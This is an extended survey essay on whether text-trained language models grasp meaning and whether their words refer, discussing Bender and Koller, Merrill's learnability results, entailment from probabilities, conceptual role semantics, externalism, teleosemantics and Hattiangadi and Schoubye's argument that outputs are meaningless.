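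Their remarks on translation show the same difficulty. Some systems learn to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their view, but that the lesson might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That could be true, but if they can reinterpret every success this way, their claim no longer predicts anything about what models will be able to do. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, were more cautious. They knew of no definitive reason why such models could never understand language, and they did not think it obvious that the models ever would.

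### What a learner can find out by asking what is equal

Since thought experiments had not settled the matter, some researchers tried to prove what text can and cannot teach. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, started from unit tests. They gave an imaginary learner more help than any real text could, by allowing it to ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The answer, for expressions e and e′ in the context κ, is

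ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

An expression's context is the text on either side of it. In a language that contains only sums, "2+6" equals 8 wherever it appears. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. A language with variables is not strongly transparent, since "x + 6" equals 8 in the program "x = 2; x + 6" but 11 in "x = 5; x + 6".

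The learner must turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't make any queries, then takes two of these representations and a context, and must decide whether the expressions are equal in that context. The learner has "emulated" the meaning if the second program can always do this for every language in the class under study.

For strongly transparent languages this is always possible. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, checks whether each one equals the expression, and stores the position of the first match. For both "2+6" and "5+3" the first match is "8", so both get the same position number, and the second program only has to compare numbers. Because values never change with context, one comparison is enough for every context.

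This method shows which expressions belong together, but not that "8" has anything to do with eight apples. It therefore recovers meaning only in the sense of relations between expressions, which is less than Bender and Koller's definition requires.

The negative result concerns languages that are not strongly transparent. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages whose programs each check whether a number n is less than a number M. The learner can see n, which differs from program to program, but not M, which is fixed within each language and may be infinite. If the learner asks whether the check is equal to "True" for many values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes, M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and whenever it does, some finite M would have produced the same answers as an infinite one. Because it can't tell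 these two languages apart, it will be wrong about some larger n in at least one of them. So no learner can emulate every language in this family.

The proof is correct, but it shows little about grounding. A learner who could run the programs and see the results would also fail, because running the check for n = 1,000 gives the same information as asking whether the check equals "True". The learner fails because it has only finitely many observations, whether of text or of anything else. The result also depends on requiring the learner to be perfect. If no program used a number above a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would be enough. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows no errors and that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

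The result also does not mean that variables always prevent learning. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested this with real networks. They invented a language of logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and trained a model with GPT-2's design on hundreds of millions of equations between formulas with the same truth value. No equation plainly stated that a formula was true. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to judge whether two new formulas had the same value.

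| Language | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Values never depend on context | 98.8% |
| Values can depend on context | 79.9% |

Context made the task harder, but the model still did far better than chance. The results also depended on the test. A second model, trained to fill in missing words, scored only 50.1% on the transparent language by this method, but 95.4% when the researchers had it give the value of a single formula. Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-2 and BERT dealt poorly with English sentences that can become true or false when one name for a thing is swapped for another, as in Saba's example of Mary and √256. Those models are now very old, so this finding is weak evidence about current ones.

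### Reading entailment off probabilities

For ordinary language, entailment is a more useful relation between expressions than equality. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, showed that under certain assumptions the probabilities of texts contain the information needed to determine whether one sentence entails another.

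In their simplest case, a speaker chooses at random among all the true sentences. Suppose that John is equally likely to have one cat or two, and that there are only three sentences: "John has a cat", "John has two cats" and "John has only one cat." Either way, exactly two of the sentences are true. A speaker who knows how many cats John has says two sentences, which may be the same.

| First remark | Second remark | Probability |
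|---|---|---|
| John has two cats | John has two cats | 1/8 |
| John has two cats | John has a cat | 1/8 |
| John has a cat | John has a cat | 1/4 |
| John has a cat | John has two cats | 1/8 |

A speaker who has just said "John has two cats" is as likely to add "John has a cat" as to repeat the sentence, because if John has two cats, he has a cat. A speaker who has just said "John has a cat" is less likely to add "John has two cats" than to repeat the sentence, because John may have only one. For speakers who behave this way, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when p(xy), the probability of saying x and then y, equals p(xx), the probability of saying x twice. Someone who knew only these probabilities, and nothing about cats, could use this rule to find out which sentence entails which.

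Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that cooperative speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore described a speaker who weighs how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it. For this speaker, x entails y when

p(xy) / p(x, stop) = p(yy) / p(y, stop)

where "stop" means that the text ends there. The left side compares adding y after x with saying nothing more. If x entails y, adding y tells the listener nothing new, so only the effort of saying it counts. Repeating y straight after y is equally uninformative and takes the same effort, so the two sides match.

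The proof assumes that the model assigns every text its exact probability, that speakers avoid redundancy, and that listeners take in everything they hear. Merrill and colleagues later found that the formula can also give a false positive when two sentences nearly contradict each other. The probabilities are also very hard to estimate by counting. They calculated that sentences of four words would require about 10 billion sentences of data, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on, and that sentences of ten words would require about ten million times as much. A model can do better than counting because it generalises, but training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, since people rarely say the same thing twice in a row.

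In a test with an artificial language of seven expressions, the formula worked better than chance. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to ordinary English, using models from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2. The models' probabilities helped to identify entailment, and models that were better at predicting text were generally better at this too. But in most of the tests, sentences that followed from the preceding text were more likely than the theory predicted, so a high score indicated entailment when it should have indicated the opposite.

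The likely reason is that people are more redundant than Grice's principles suggest. The researchers searched books, news, reviews and other sources for sentences that were entailed by the five before them. These made up about 0.2% to 1.9% of sentences, depending on the source, while speakers who avoided redundancy would have produced at most about 0.001%. Many repeated a point for emphasis, and others stated a conclusion, as when a reviewer made several complaints about the oysters and then said they were disappointing. The 2024 experiment therefore undermines the theory of how people write but supports the broader claim that text carries information about entailment and that models pick some of it up. It is also a demanding way to look for that information, because it uses only the probabilities of whole sentences and not the model's answers to questions.

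### The ambiguity barrier

Even perfect knowledge of which sentences entail which might not settle what the sentences are about. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) argues from this that LLMs understand nothing. He models a language as a one-to-one match between a set of concepts and a set of words, and says that people learn the concepts, the words and the match, while an LLM learns only how likely each word is in each context.

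Nissani then imagines two communities, such as humans and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. By coincidence, they have the same number of concepts, use the same words, and combine those words with the same probabilities. An LLM trained on text from one world would be identical to an LLM trained on text from the other. Nothing in the model could determine whether a word stood for the human concept or the ant one, so Nissani concludes that its words are completely detached from meaning.

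Nissani defends the coincidence with the principle that whatever exists is possible. Since one community produces these probabilities, he argues, another could too. But the existence of human text shows only that such text is possible, not that creatures with entirely different concepts could produce it. In the small dictionary that defined "light" as "not dark", the entry for "moon" was enough to stop "light" and "dark" from being interchangeable, and a large body of text contains far more such constraints. The ants would need one thing that fits every sentence about rain and another that fits every sentence about umbrellas, and the two would have to fit together throughout their science, history and gossip. That may be possible, but Nissani has not shown it.

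If Nissani is right that two very different worlds could conceivably produce the same text, then the text's interpretation is underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. People face this problem too. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "rabbit parts still attached to each other", and pointing at more rabbits would not help to decide. Nissani's argument also works with nerve signals in place of text. Two very different worlds could conceivably send the same signals to a brain, but few people would conclude that nobody understands anything.

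Nissani answers that people, unlike LLMs, have also learned concepts and how those concepts match words. But people learned these from a finite amount of experience, which is open to the same doubt. He also asserts that LLMs evidently have no concepts inside them. He cites recordings of human brain cells that respond to one particular person or thing, whether it appears as a picture or a name. He offers no comparable evidence about LLMs, and experiments would be needed to find out whether they contain anything similar.

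Still, a person unsure whether a word means rain can go outside when the forecast uses it and rule out many of the alternatives, while a text-only model can check only against more text. If a word's meaning depends only on what the learner could work out from its evidence, the model's words may well be more ambiguous than a person's. But the model's training text came from one of the two worlds, and the people who wrote "rain" there were writing about rain. If that history helps determine what a word refers to, the model's "rain" could refer to rain even if the model had no way of ruling out the ants.

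## Does meaning require reference to the world?

An octopus that had only listened in on people's messages might use the word "coconut" perfectly but be unable to pick out a coconut on the beach. Bender and Koller would conclude that it had not learned what the word meant. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument is circular because it assumes that meaning depends on reference. In their view, the octopus lacks only part of the word's meaning.

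Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes two kinds of semantics, or meaning. Inferential semantics concerns how words and sentences relate to one another. Someone who knows that buying a car means buying a vehicle has grasped part of the inferential semantics of "car". Referential semantics concerns how words relate to things and events in the world. Someone who can point out the cars in a street has grasped part of the referential semantics of "car".

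### Five positions

Søgaard sorts researchers' published views by which kind of semantics they attribute to pretrained LLMs, which kind they attribute to chatbots (LLMs trained further on dialogue and human feedback), and what they think makes the words refer. He cites, among others, the philosophers Matthew Mandelkern and Patrick Butlin and the linguist Tal Linzen.

| Who | Pretrained LLMs have | Chatbots have | What makes the words refer |
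|---|---|---|---|
| Searle; Bender and Koller | Neither kind | Neither kind | Nothing |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Inferential | Inferential | Nothing |
| Søgaard's earlier work | Both | Both | The model's internal structure matches the structure of the world |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Both | Both | The model gets its words from people who used them to refer |
| Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière | Inferential | Both | The model learns from human feedback |

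Søgaard suspects that Searle, Bender and Koller disagree with Piantadosi and Hill mostly about what to call "syntax". An LLM is too small to memorise all its training text, so it has to guess, and guessing well requires something like the knowledge that cars are vehicles. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) goes further, arguing that even a program that follows rules mechanically has to recognise each symbol and its place among the others, which he counts as a minimal kind of meaning. But the man in Searle's Chinese room does this with every character, and Searle holds that he still understands no Chinese.

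Søgaard's standard for inferential semantics is also low. A system needs a network of concepts that covers a good share of everyday life, with links people can recognise, such as "is a kind of". He accepts that WordNet, one of the dictionaries Harnad's group analysed, could count as such a network. Hardly anyone thinks WordNet understands English, so having the network cannot be enough. The system must at least use it to draw new inferences, as an LLM does.

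Søgaard challenges the view that only chatbots can refer by imagining a pretrained model so good that the further training that makes it a chatbot changes none of its parameters. The chatbot would be identical to the original model, yet on this view only the chatbot's words, and those of its later copies, would refer. He finds this absurd. Someone who thinks that reference depends on history might not, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in where it came from. Søgaard himself takes a sixth position, that both internal structure and links to a community can make words refer. He thinks structure probably matters more for colour words and history for names.

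### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, traces this idea to the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars. The word "and" is the simplest case. According to *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, a mental symbol means "and" if accepting P and accepting Q leads a thinker to accept the two joined by that symbol, and accepting the joined pair leads the thinker to accept each part. There is no object for "and" to refer to, and its meaning seems complete without one.

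Piantadosi and Hill take another example from Block, the law that force equals mass times acceleration:

f = m · a

The equation F = ma doesn't define any of its three terms separately, but it does state how they are related. Most people who use it can't explain what a force or a mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about it are still meaningful. Piantadosi and Hill also point to words such as "justice" and "wit", which have no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. People can reason about the King of San Francisco, who does not exist, and infer that he would presumably live in the Presidio. A treaty is not the paper it is written on, since it remains valid if someone burns the paper. Van Duijn and colleagues add "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people do not get directly from perception.

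The example of "prime number" is evidence only that meaning doesn't require perception, because the term may still refer to 2, 3 and 5 even though nobody can see them. "Perpetual motion machine" combines words for things that people have seen, which Harnad's view allows. To undermine that view, Piantadosi and Hill have to show that even a word for an ordinary object gets its meaning mainly from its role.

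### What a text-trained model can know about postage stamps

Piantadosi and Hill argue that none of a postage stamp's physical features are essential, although most people imagine a small paper rectangle. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. Intelligent ants might use scents. A stamp is, roughly, something that people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and changes when they do. Once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew without being told that they could buy stamps with them.

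| Question | Answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Why does a letter need a stamp? | To show that someone has paid for delivery | How stamps relate to payment and delivery |
| Could a post office issue glass stamps? | Yes, if its staff could still check them | What stamps are for |
| Can a sender reuse a stamp? | No, it paid for one delivery | What the payment buys |
| Is a perfect forgery a postage stamp? | No, though it looks like one | Who issued it |
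| What might a small paper rectangle with perforated edges and a price be? | A postage stamp | How people describe stamps |
| Which thing in this drawer is a stamp? | The one on the left | Seeing the drawer |

A model trained only on text can reproduce all of these inferences except the last. It may never have read about glass stamps, but it can combine what people have written about stamps and about glass. The forgery supports Piantadosi and Hill particularly well, because its appearance is misleading while its role gives the right answer. Even the drawer is no longer a problem once someone describes its contents.

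Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who didn't yet know that water was H₂O. Those people couldn't have identified water by its chemistry, but the word "water" already meant something to them, and the discovery enriched that meaning. The comparison overlooks that people could identify water in other ways, such as by drinking it, while the octopus has no way of identifying a coconut.

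Piantadosi and Hill, like Michael, argue that a learner could recover conceptual roles from text by working backwards from effects to causes, much as astronomers can learn about gravity from the movements of the moon. In some physical systems where several quantities change together, a record of just one quantity is enough to reconstruct the pattern of the whole. Nobody has shown that language meets the conditions for this, and Piantadosi and Hill use the example mainly to warn that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover. A more concrete example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was never given a zinc ion, but it often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belonged. The protein shapes in its data reflected the missing ions, and text may reflect weight or solidity in the same way.

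### Sense without reference

In 1892, the logician Gottlob Frege drew a related distinction between a name's reference and its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but people once thought they were different objects, so the two names must differ in some kind of meaning. Frege called this the name's sense, the way it presents what it refers to. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes Frege's comparison with someone looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference, the image inside the telescope is the sense, and the image on the observer's retina is a private impression.

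Some of Frege's account of sense fits LLMs well. He thought that anyone who knew a language well enough could grasp the senses of its expressions, and that an expression could have a sense without a reference. His example was "the least rapidly convergent series", which provably does not exist. Schüle adds that models trained on similar text learn similar representations, which anyone with access can inspect, so what they learn is not private in the way a retinal image is. But a text-only model has no perception, so it cannot know which chair someone means by "this chair".

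The philosopher Michael Dummett described sense as a means of determining reference, and Gareth Evans thought that sense without reference was impossible. Frege's telescope analogy seems to support them, because a telescope would show no image of the moon if there were no moon. But a model can learn from text that the evening star is the bright object low in the west after sunset. That description picks out Venus, although the model can't look for it itself.

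*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) turns Frege's distinction into a test. Translations and paraphrases can present the same thing through different senses, so a model that grasps the reference should treat them consistently. For example, it should give the same answer to differently worded versions of an addition problem. An inconsistent model would clearly be missing something, but consistency wouldn't prove that a model grasps the reference, because it might know only which expressions go together, like the imaginary learner that matched "2+6" with "5+3".

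### Use includes what people do

Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. People use words to give orders, tell jokes, warn and console one another, and he called such activities language-games. If knowing what a word means is being able to use it, then an LLM that can explain stamps and joke about them seems to know a good deal about what words mean, without needing a mental picture or an object for each one.

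However, using a word in this sense involves much more than placing it near other words. *Distribution is not enough*, by Lücking, Cooper and colleagues, criticises researchers who equate use with occurrence in collections of text. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. A transcript would include the word but not the assistant's action. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, adds that following a rule takes a community that can correct mistakes, so producing the right pattern is not enough. Like Floridi and colleagues, he holds that an LLM only supplies sentences for people in such a community to judge.

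An LLM that operates a web browser can buy postage, so its use of "stamp" is now connected to action as well as talk. This would not satisfy Fenoglio, because his test concerns a system's standing among people, not its abilities. He accepts that no behaviour could pass the test, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems that standing. Ruling out behaviour protects his view from counterexamples, but it also makes the test a doubtful guide to understanding. A two-year-old understands "milk" even though nobody holds her responsible for her claims. Fenoglio could reply that adults are bringing her into the practice by correcting her. But people also correct LLMs, and Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, interpret negative feedback in training as the kind of sanction that norms require.

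### Which links count, and what are they about?

If a word's meaning is its role in inference, we need to know which inferences belong to that role. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that people might infer that brown cows are dangerous, but this is a fact about the cows, not part of what "brown cow" means. If every inference counted, learning anything new about cows would change the meaning of "cow". In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block describes a way to avoid this by letting only a small part of the network of inferences determine each meaning, so that "chase" means something like "try to catch".

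*Language Models and Meaning* argues that a text-only model cannot distinguish truths of meaning from truths of fact, since both are just likely sequences of words. "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true because of what the word means, while "A scalpel is sharp" is true because of what scalpels are like. Arai and Tsugawa reply, following Quine, that people can't draw a clean line between the two kinds of truth either. Current chatbots also sort the two sentences correctly when asked. Deciding which links count toward a word's meaning is a serious problem for conceptual role theories, but it affects their account of people just as much.

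Even a complete network of concepts might not determine what those concepts refer to. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that, given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that match any pattern. So a network of concepts about stamps and letters also matches some set of relations among grains of sand. This problem is more general than the one raised by Nissani's ants, because it doesn't require a coincidence between two communities.

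Søgaard answers that the distances between a model's vectors are fixed, and that the links in its network are ones people recognise, such as closeness in time. Relations invented among grains of sand to fit the pattern would lack these features. This makes an accidental match much less likely. But his answer relies partly on people to recognise the links, and Harnad wanted to know how meaning could belong to the system itself. Some supporters of conceptual role therefore adopt a two-factor theory, in which meaning consists of a concept's role in the mind and its relation to the world. They avoid Newman's objection by giving up the claim that roles are enough for meaning.

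### Does the network need an anchor?

The philosopher Robert Brandom bases meaning on inferences such as "This is an apple, so it is a fruit", which people accept without adding the premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa think that LLMs learn inferences in much the same way, from patterns in text rather than rules of logic. But Brandom's theory also includes the situations in which people apply a word, so seeing an apple can entitle someone to call it one. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that text-only models fit only a more extreme theory, "hyper-inferentialism", which excludes perception and which Brandom does not hold. A multimodal model could fit Brandom's own version.

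Arai and Tsugawa also argue that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to say that apples were rainbow-colored, and it could not look at one to check. They accept that such a model is, in the philosopher John McDowell's phrase, "frictionless spinning in a void", and conclude that truth for chatbots should mean agreement reached between models and people. This definition has a serious drawback, because apples would still not be rainbow-colored if everyone agreed that they were.

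A better reply is that real training text also contains evidence against a false sentence. If someone changed one sentence to say that apples are some other color, many recipes, fairy tales and descriptions of paintings would still call them red, because people have looked at apples. This evidence is second-hand, and someone who altered enough of the text could remove it, but nobody has done that to the text LLMs actually learn from.

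### Consequences for the grounding argument

If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a text-only model lacks parts of some concepts because it lacks experience. It would miss little of "treaty" and "prime number" but more of "heavy" and "lavender". Words could have meaning without being tied to things, so it would no longer matter whether only perception and action can tie them. A sceptic would instead have to show that models get the roles of concepts such as weight and support wrong.

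If they are wrong because meaning does require reference, the grounding argument could still succeed, but it would still need that extra premise about perception and action. If Fenoglio is right that the model lacks a place in a human practice, the grounding argument is wrong about what is missing, and giving the model a camera would not help. If the network needs only an anchor in perception, a small one might be enough, as it was for Michael's octopus once he came ashore.

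## Can a language model's words refer to things?

People can talk about Napoleon or electrons without having perceived either, so perception can't be the only way to connect a word to a thing. Philosophers have tried to explain the connection by the word's history, by what a speaker's inner states were selected to do, and by what the speaker intends. They developed these accounts for people and other animals, and the accounts lead to different conclusions about whether an LLM's words refer to things.

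### Words with a history

Suppose Luke, a student, has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He believes it and texts it to a friend. His message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would have been talking about Gödel, and his message would have been true.

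Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this example to explain externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on history and community as well as on what is in the speaker's head. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's version, someone names a person or thing, others pick up the name, and a chain of such borrowings leads from Luke's message back to Peano. Hilary Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

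Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because people on each planet had been using it for the liquid found there.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to LLMs. If a model learns from the article that Luke read and then produces the same false sentence, its word "Peano" may also have a chain leading back to Peano. Bender and Koller are right that the pattern of words in a text doesn't determine what the words refer to, but people's words don't get their reference from such patterns either. The words in a model's training text already have histories of use, and a word's history can determine what it refers to even if the speaker knows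 nothing about that history. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though he couldn't recognize one.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Ants might leave a trail in the sand that happens to spell "Peano", but it would refer to nobody, because ants don't belong to a community of speakers. The question is whether a model belongs to such a community, as Luke does. Their main evidence that models do belong is that chatbots seem to use language in ordinary ways.

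They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. The example is a good reply to the view that isolation alone prevents reference. But a sceptic can say that Izzy's words seem to refer because he is a human being who wants to leave.

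Externalism also requires so little for reference that referring to something is weak evidence of understanding. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a person can refer to beeches without being able to recognise one.

### Does borrowing a word require an intention?

Kripke himself added the condition that someone who picks up a word from other people borrows its reference only if they intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

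Mandelkern and Linzen accept that referring to things may require an intention to use words as other people do, provided that the intention can be very slight. Young children refer to things without thinking about reference or communities, so it would be unfair to demand this of a model. A child presumably has some implicit tendency to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether LLMs have anything similar, since the answer may depend on whether intentions require consciousness or goals of one's own.

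The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2021 that reference need not involve intentions. In their view, a system's word can refer to whatever was the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that this view can pick out the wrong person when people share a name, as millions of people called Muhammad do. If a boxer were the main source of the information a chatbot associates with that name, then the chatbot would be talking about the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score.

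Different people can share a name, which is a serious problem for a theory that assigns each name a single source. But the surrounding sentences usually show which person is meant, and a model can use that context to tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar case, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could mean a fruit or a bird. Researchers found in 2019 that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses.

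Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy answered Mandelkern and Linzen in 2024 with "an internalist rejoinder". Internalists hold that a word gets its meaning from something inside the individual speaker's mind, such as the concept the speaker associates with it. If they are right, the name "Peano" does not get its meaning from a chain leading back to Peano.

Internalism doesn't by itself count against the view that LLMs' words have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill's theory of conceptual roles is internalist, and they use it to argue for that view. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a conceptual role isn't enough to give even the word "and" its meaning. An electronic AND gate, which switches on only when both inputs are on, follows the same pattern as the logical rules for the word. The pattern amounts to the concept "and" only if the things it joins are already meaningful.

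### What a state was selected to do

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from states inside the model rather than from words. They published the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in February 2026. It draws on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents what it was selected or trained to carry information about. An internal state must meet two conditions to be about something in the world:

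- **Information:** the state stands in a suitable causal relation to the thing, so that it carries information about it.
- **Selection:** evolution, learning or training has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Smoke meets the information condition because fire causes it. But smoke isn't about fire, and smoke without fire is not a mistake. Some cells in the brain's visual system respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because doing so was useful. If one of these cells responds when there is no edge, it has failed to do what it was selected to do. Any state that represents the world must be able to be wrong, and the selection condition explains how this is possible.

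LLMs get their information about the world through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to the way most people know about enriched uranium, which is only from what others have told them. On their view, these people's thoughts still refer to uranium, and an LLM is one more link in the chain of testimony.

The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, not for being right about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is feedback training. Suppose a chatbot sometimes names Sydney and sometimes Canberra as the capital of Australia, and raters told to favour truthful answers choose Canberra. Training then strengthens the internal states that led to "Canberra". If those states did so because they carried information about Australia, they now have the function of carrying it. When the model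 later says "Sydney", it misrepresents Australia rather than merely producing an unlikely word. The states can have this function even if the model is often wrong, just as a prey animal's alarm represents a predator even though the animal often reacts when none is there.

One weakness of this answer is that raters can reward only answers they believe. If many of them thought Sydney was the capital, training would favour "Sydney", so the states might have the function of matching raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters' instructions ask for truth, and that the facts mostly shape raters' opinions about capitals. This reply works well for capitals, but less well for subjects where raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing one.

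The account may also include too much. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary for the Brains Blog, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that regulate temperature, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. A defender can accept that such a device represents temperature in a minimal way, because Coelho Mollo and Millière separate having states about the world from having a mind. Havlík asks what grounding then achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least refute the claim that a model's words are about nothing until a person reads them.

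Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking them improves its predictions. They also warn that a model's states may not match human concepts. Training might have selected a state because it tracks something that helps with prediction but that people have no word for.

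### Why a camera might not help

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are unnecessary if text and feedback can meet both conditions. To show that they are insufficient, the 2023 version of the paper describes an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network then learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds.

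This network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking about as richly as a person does. But like an LLM, it would have only records of other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does. They deny that linking the word to recorded sights and movements is enough to make either the word or the recordings about footballs.

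They say the same of real systems. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, unless training selected its internal states because they carry information about the objects in the picture. A language model that sends commands to a separately controlled robot does not gain any new ability to refer to things just because the robot moves. They are more interested in models that learn from the results of their own movements.

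In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) replied to the abstract of the first version, having only skimmed the rest. He agrees that the problem is connecting words with the things they refer to, but he says the connection must be the ability to recognise and handle those things. As in his argument about dictionaries, a person can learn about uranium from words alone, but only because they learned other words directly, which a text-only model never did.

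This exposes a gap in the externalists' examples. Luke can't recognise Peano, but he can recognise a person, and someone who confuses elms with beeches can recognise a tree. These cases show that a speaker who has learned many words directly can borrow more, but not that a speaker could borrow all of them. Only Izzy's case comes close to testing that, and intuitions about it are the least reliable.

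Harnad's own requirement has a gap too. The ability to recognise apples connects the word "apple" with certain sensory states, but it doesn't explain what makes those states about apples. If they are about apples because apples cause them and learning selected them for that reason, Harnad needs to explain why the same two factors aren't enough for states that a model learned from text. The indirectness of the causal route through other people's writing wouldn't explain this by itself, because he accepts an equally indirect route to uranium on the grounds that it ends in a speaker who already has some meanings.

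Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the kind of grounding that matters, but considers the vector grounding problem unsolved.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that history and training are not enough, because meaning also depends on what the producer of the words intends:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had the right kind of intentions.
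2. LLMs cannot plausibly have such intentions.
3. Therefore, the outputs of LLMs have no literal meaning.

For premise 1, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is actually a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners take her to mean the equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

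The same applies to many ordinary words. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker is comparing Malik with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with everyone. Even a word with only one meaning has that meaning by convention, and the same marks could belong to a different language with different conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a speaker must have intentions in order to use one set of conventions rather than another.

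Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. On their view, her intending to talk about the animal just means that a thought containing the animal concept caused her to speak. She doesn't have to plan each word consciously. Likewise, Luke borrows the name "Peano" by forming a concept from what he read. If he later gave the name to a pet, he would form a second concept, and that concept would explain why he said "Peano" when calling the pet.

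This makes premise 2 partly a claim about what goes on inside LLMs, and some of the support for it is weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the writer had in mind. That is true only of a token's initial vector, as the clusters in BERT show. They also describe a model breaking "How" into single letters, but common tokenizers keep frequent words whole. Finally, they say that a model asked for directions to New York University has no memories of the place, only of which tokens tend to occur together. But a model may have learned about places by learning about tokens, and only research on its internal states can show whether it has.

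Their strongest argument is that a model learns which token to produce throughout training, so any intention it has is to produce the right token. They think feedback training doesn't change this, because it only changes which tokens count as right. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that what counts as right matters a great deal. Evolution favoured animals that left more offspring, but this doesn't mean that an animal's eyes represent only offspring.

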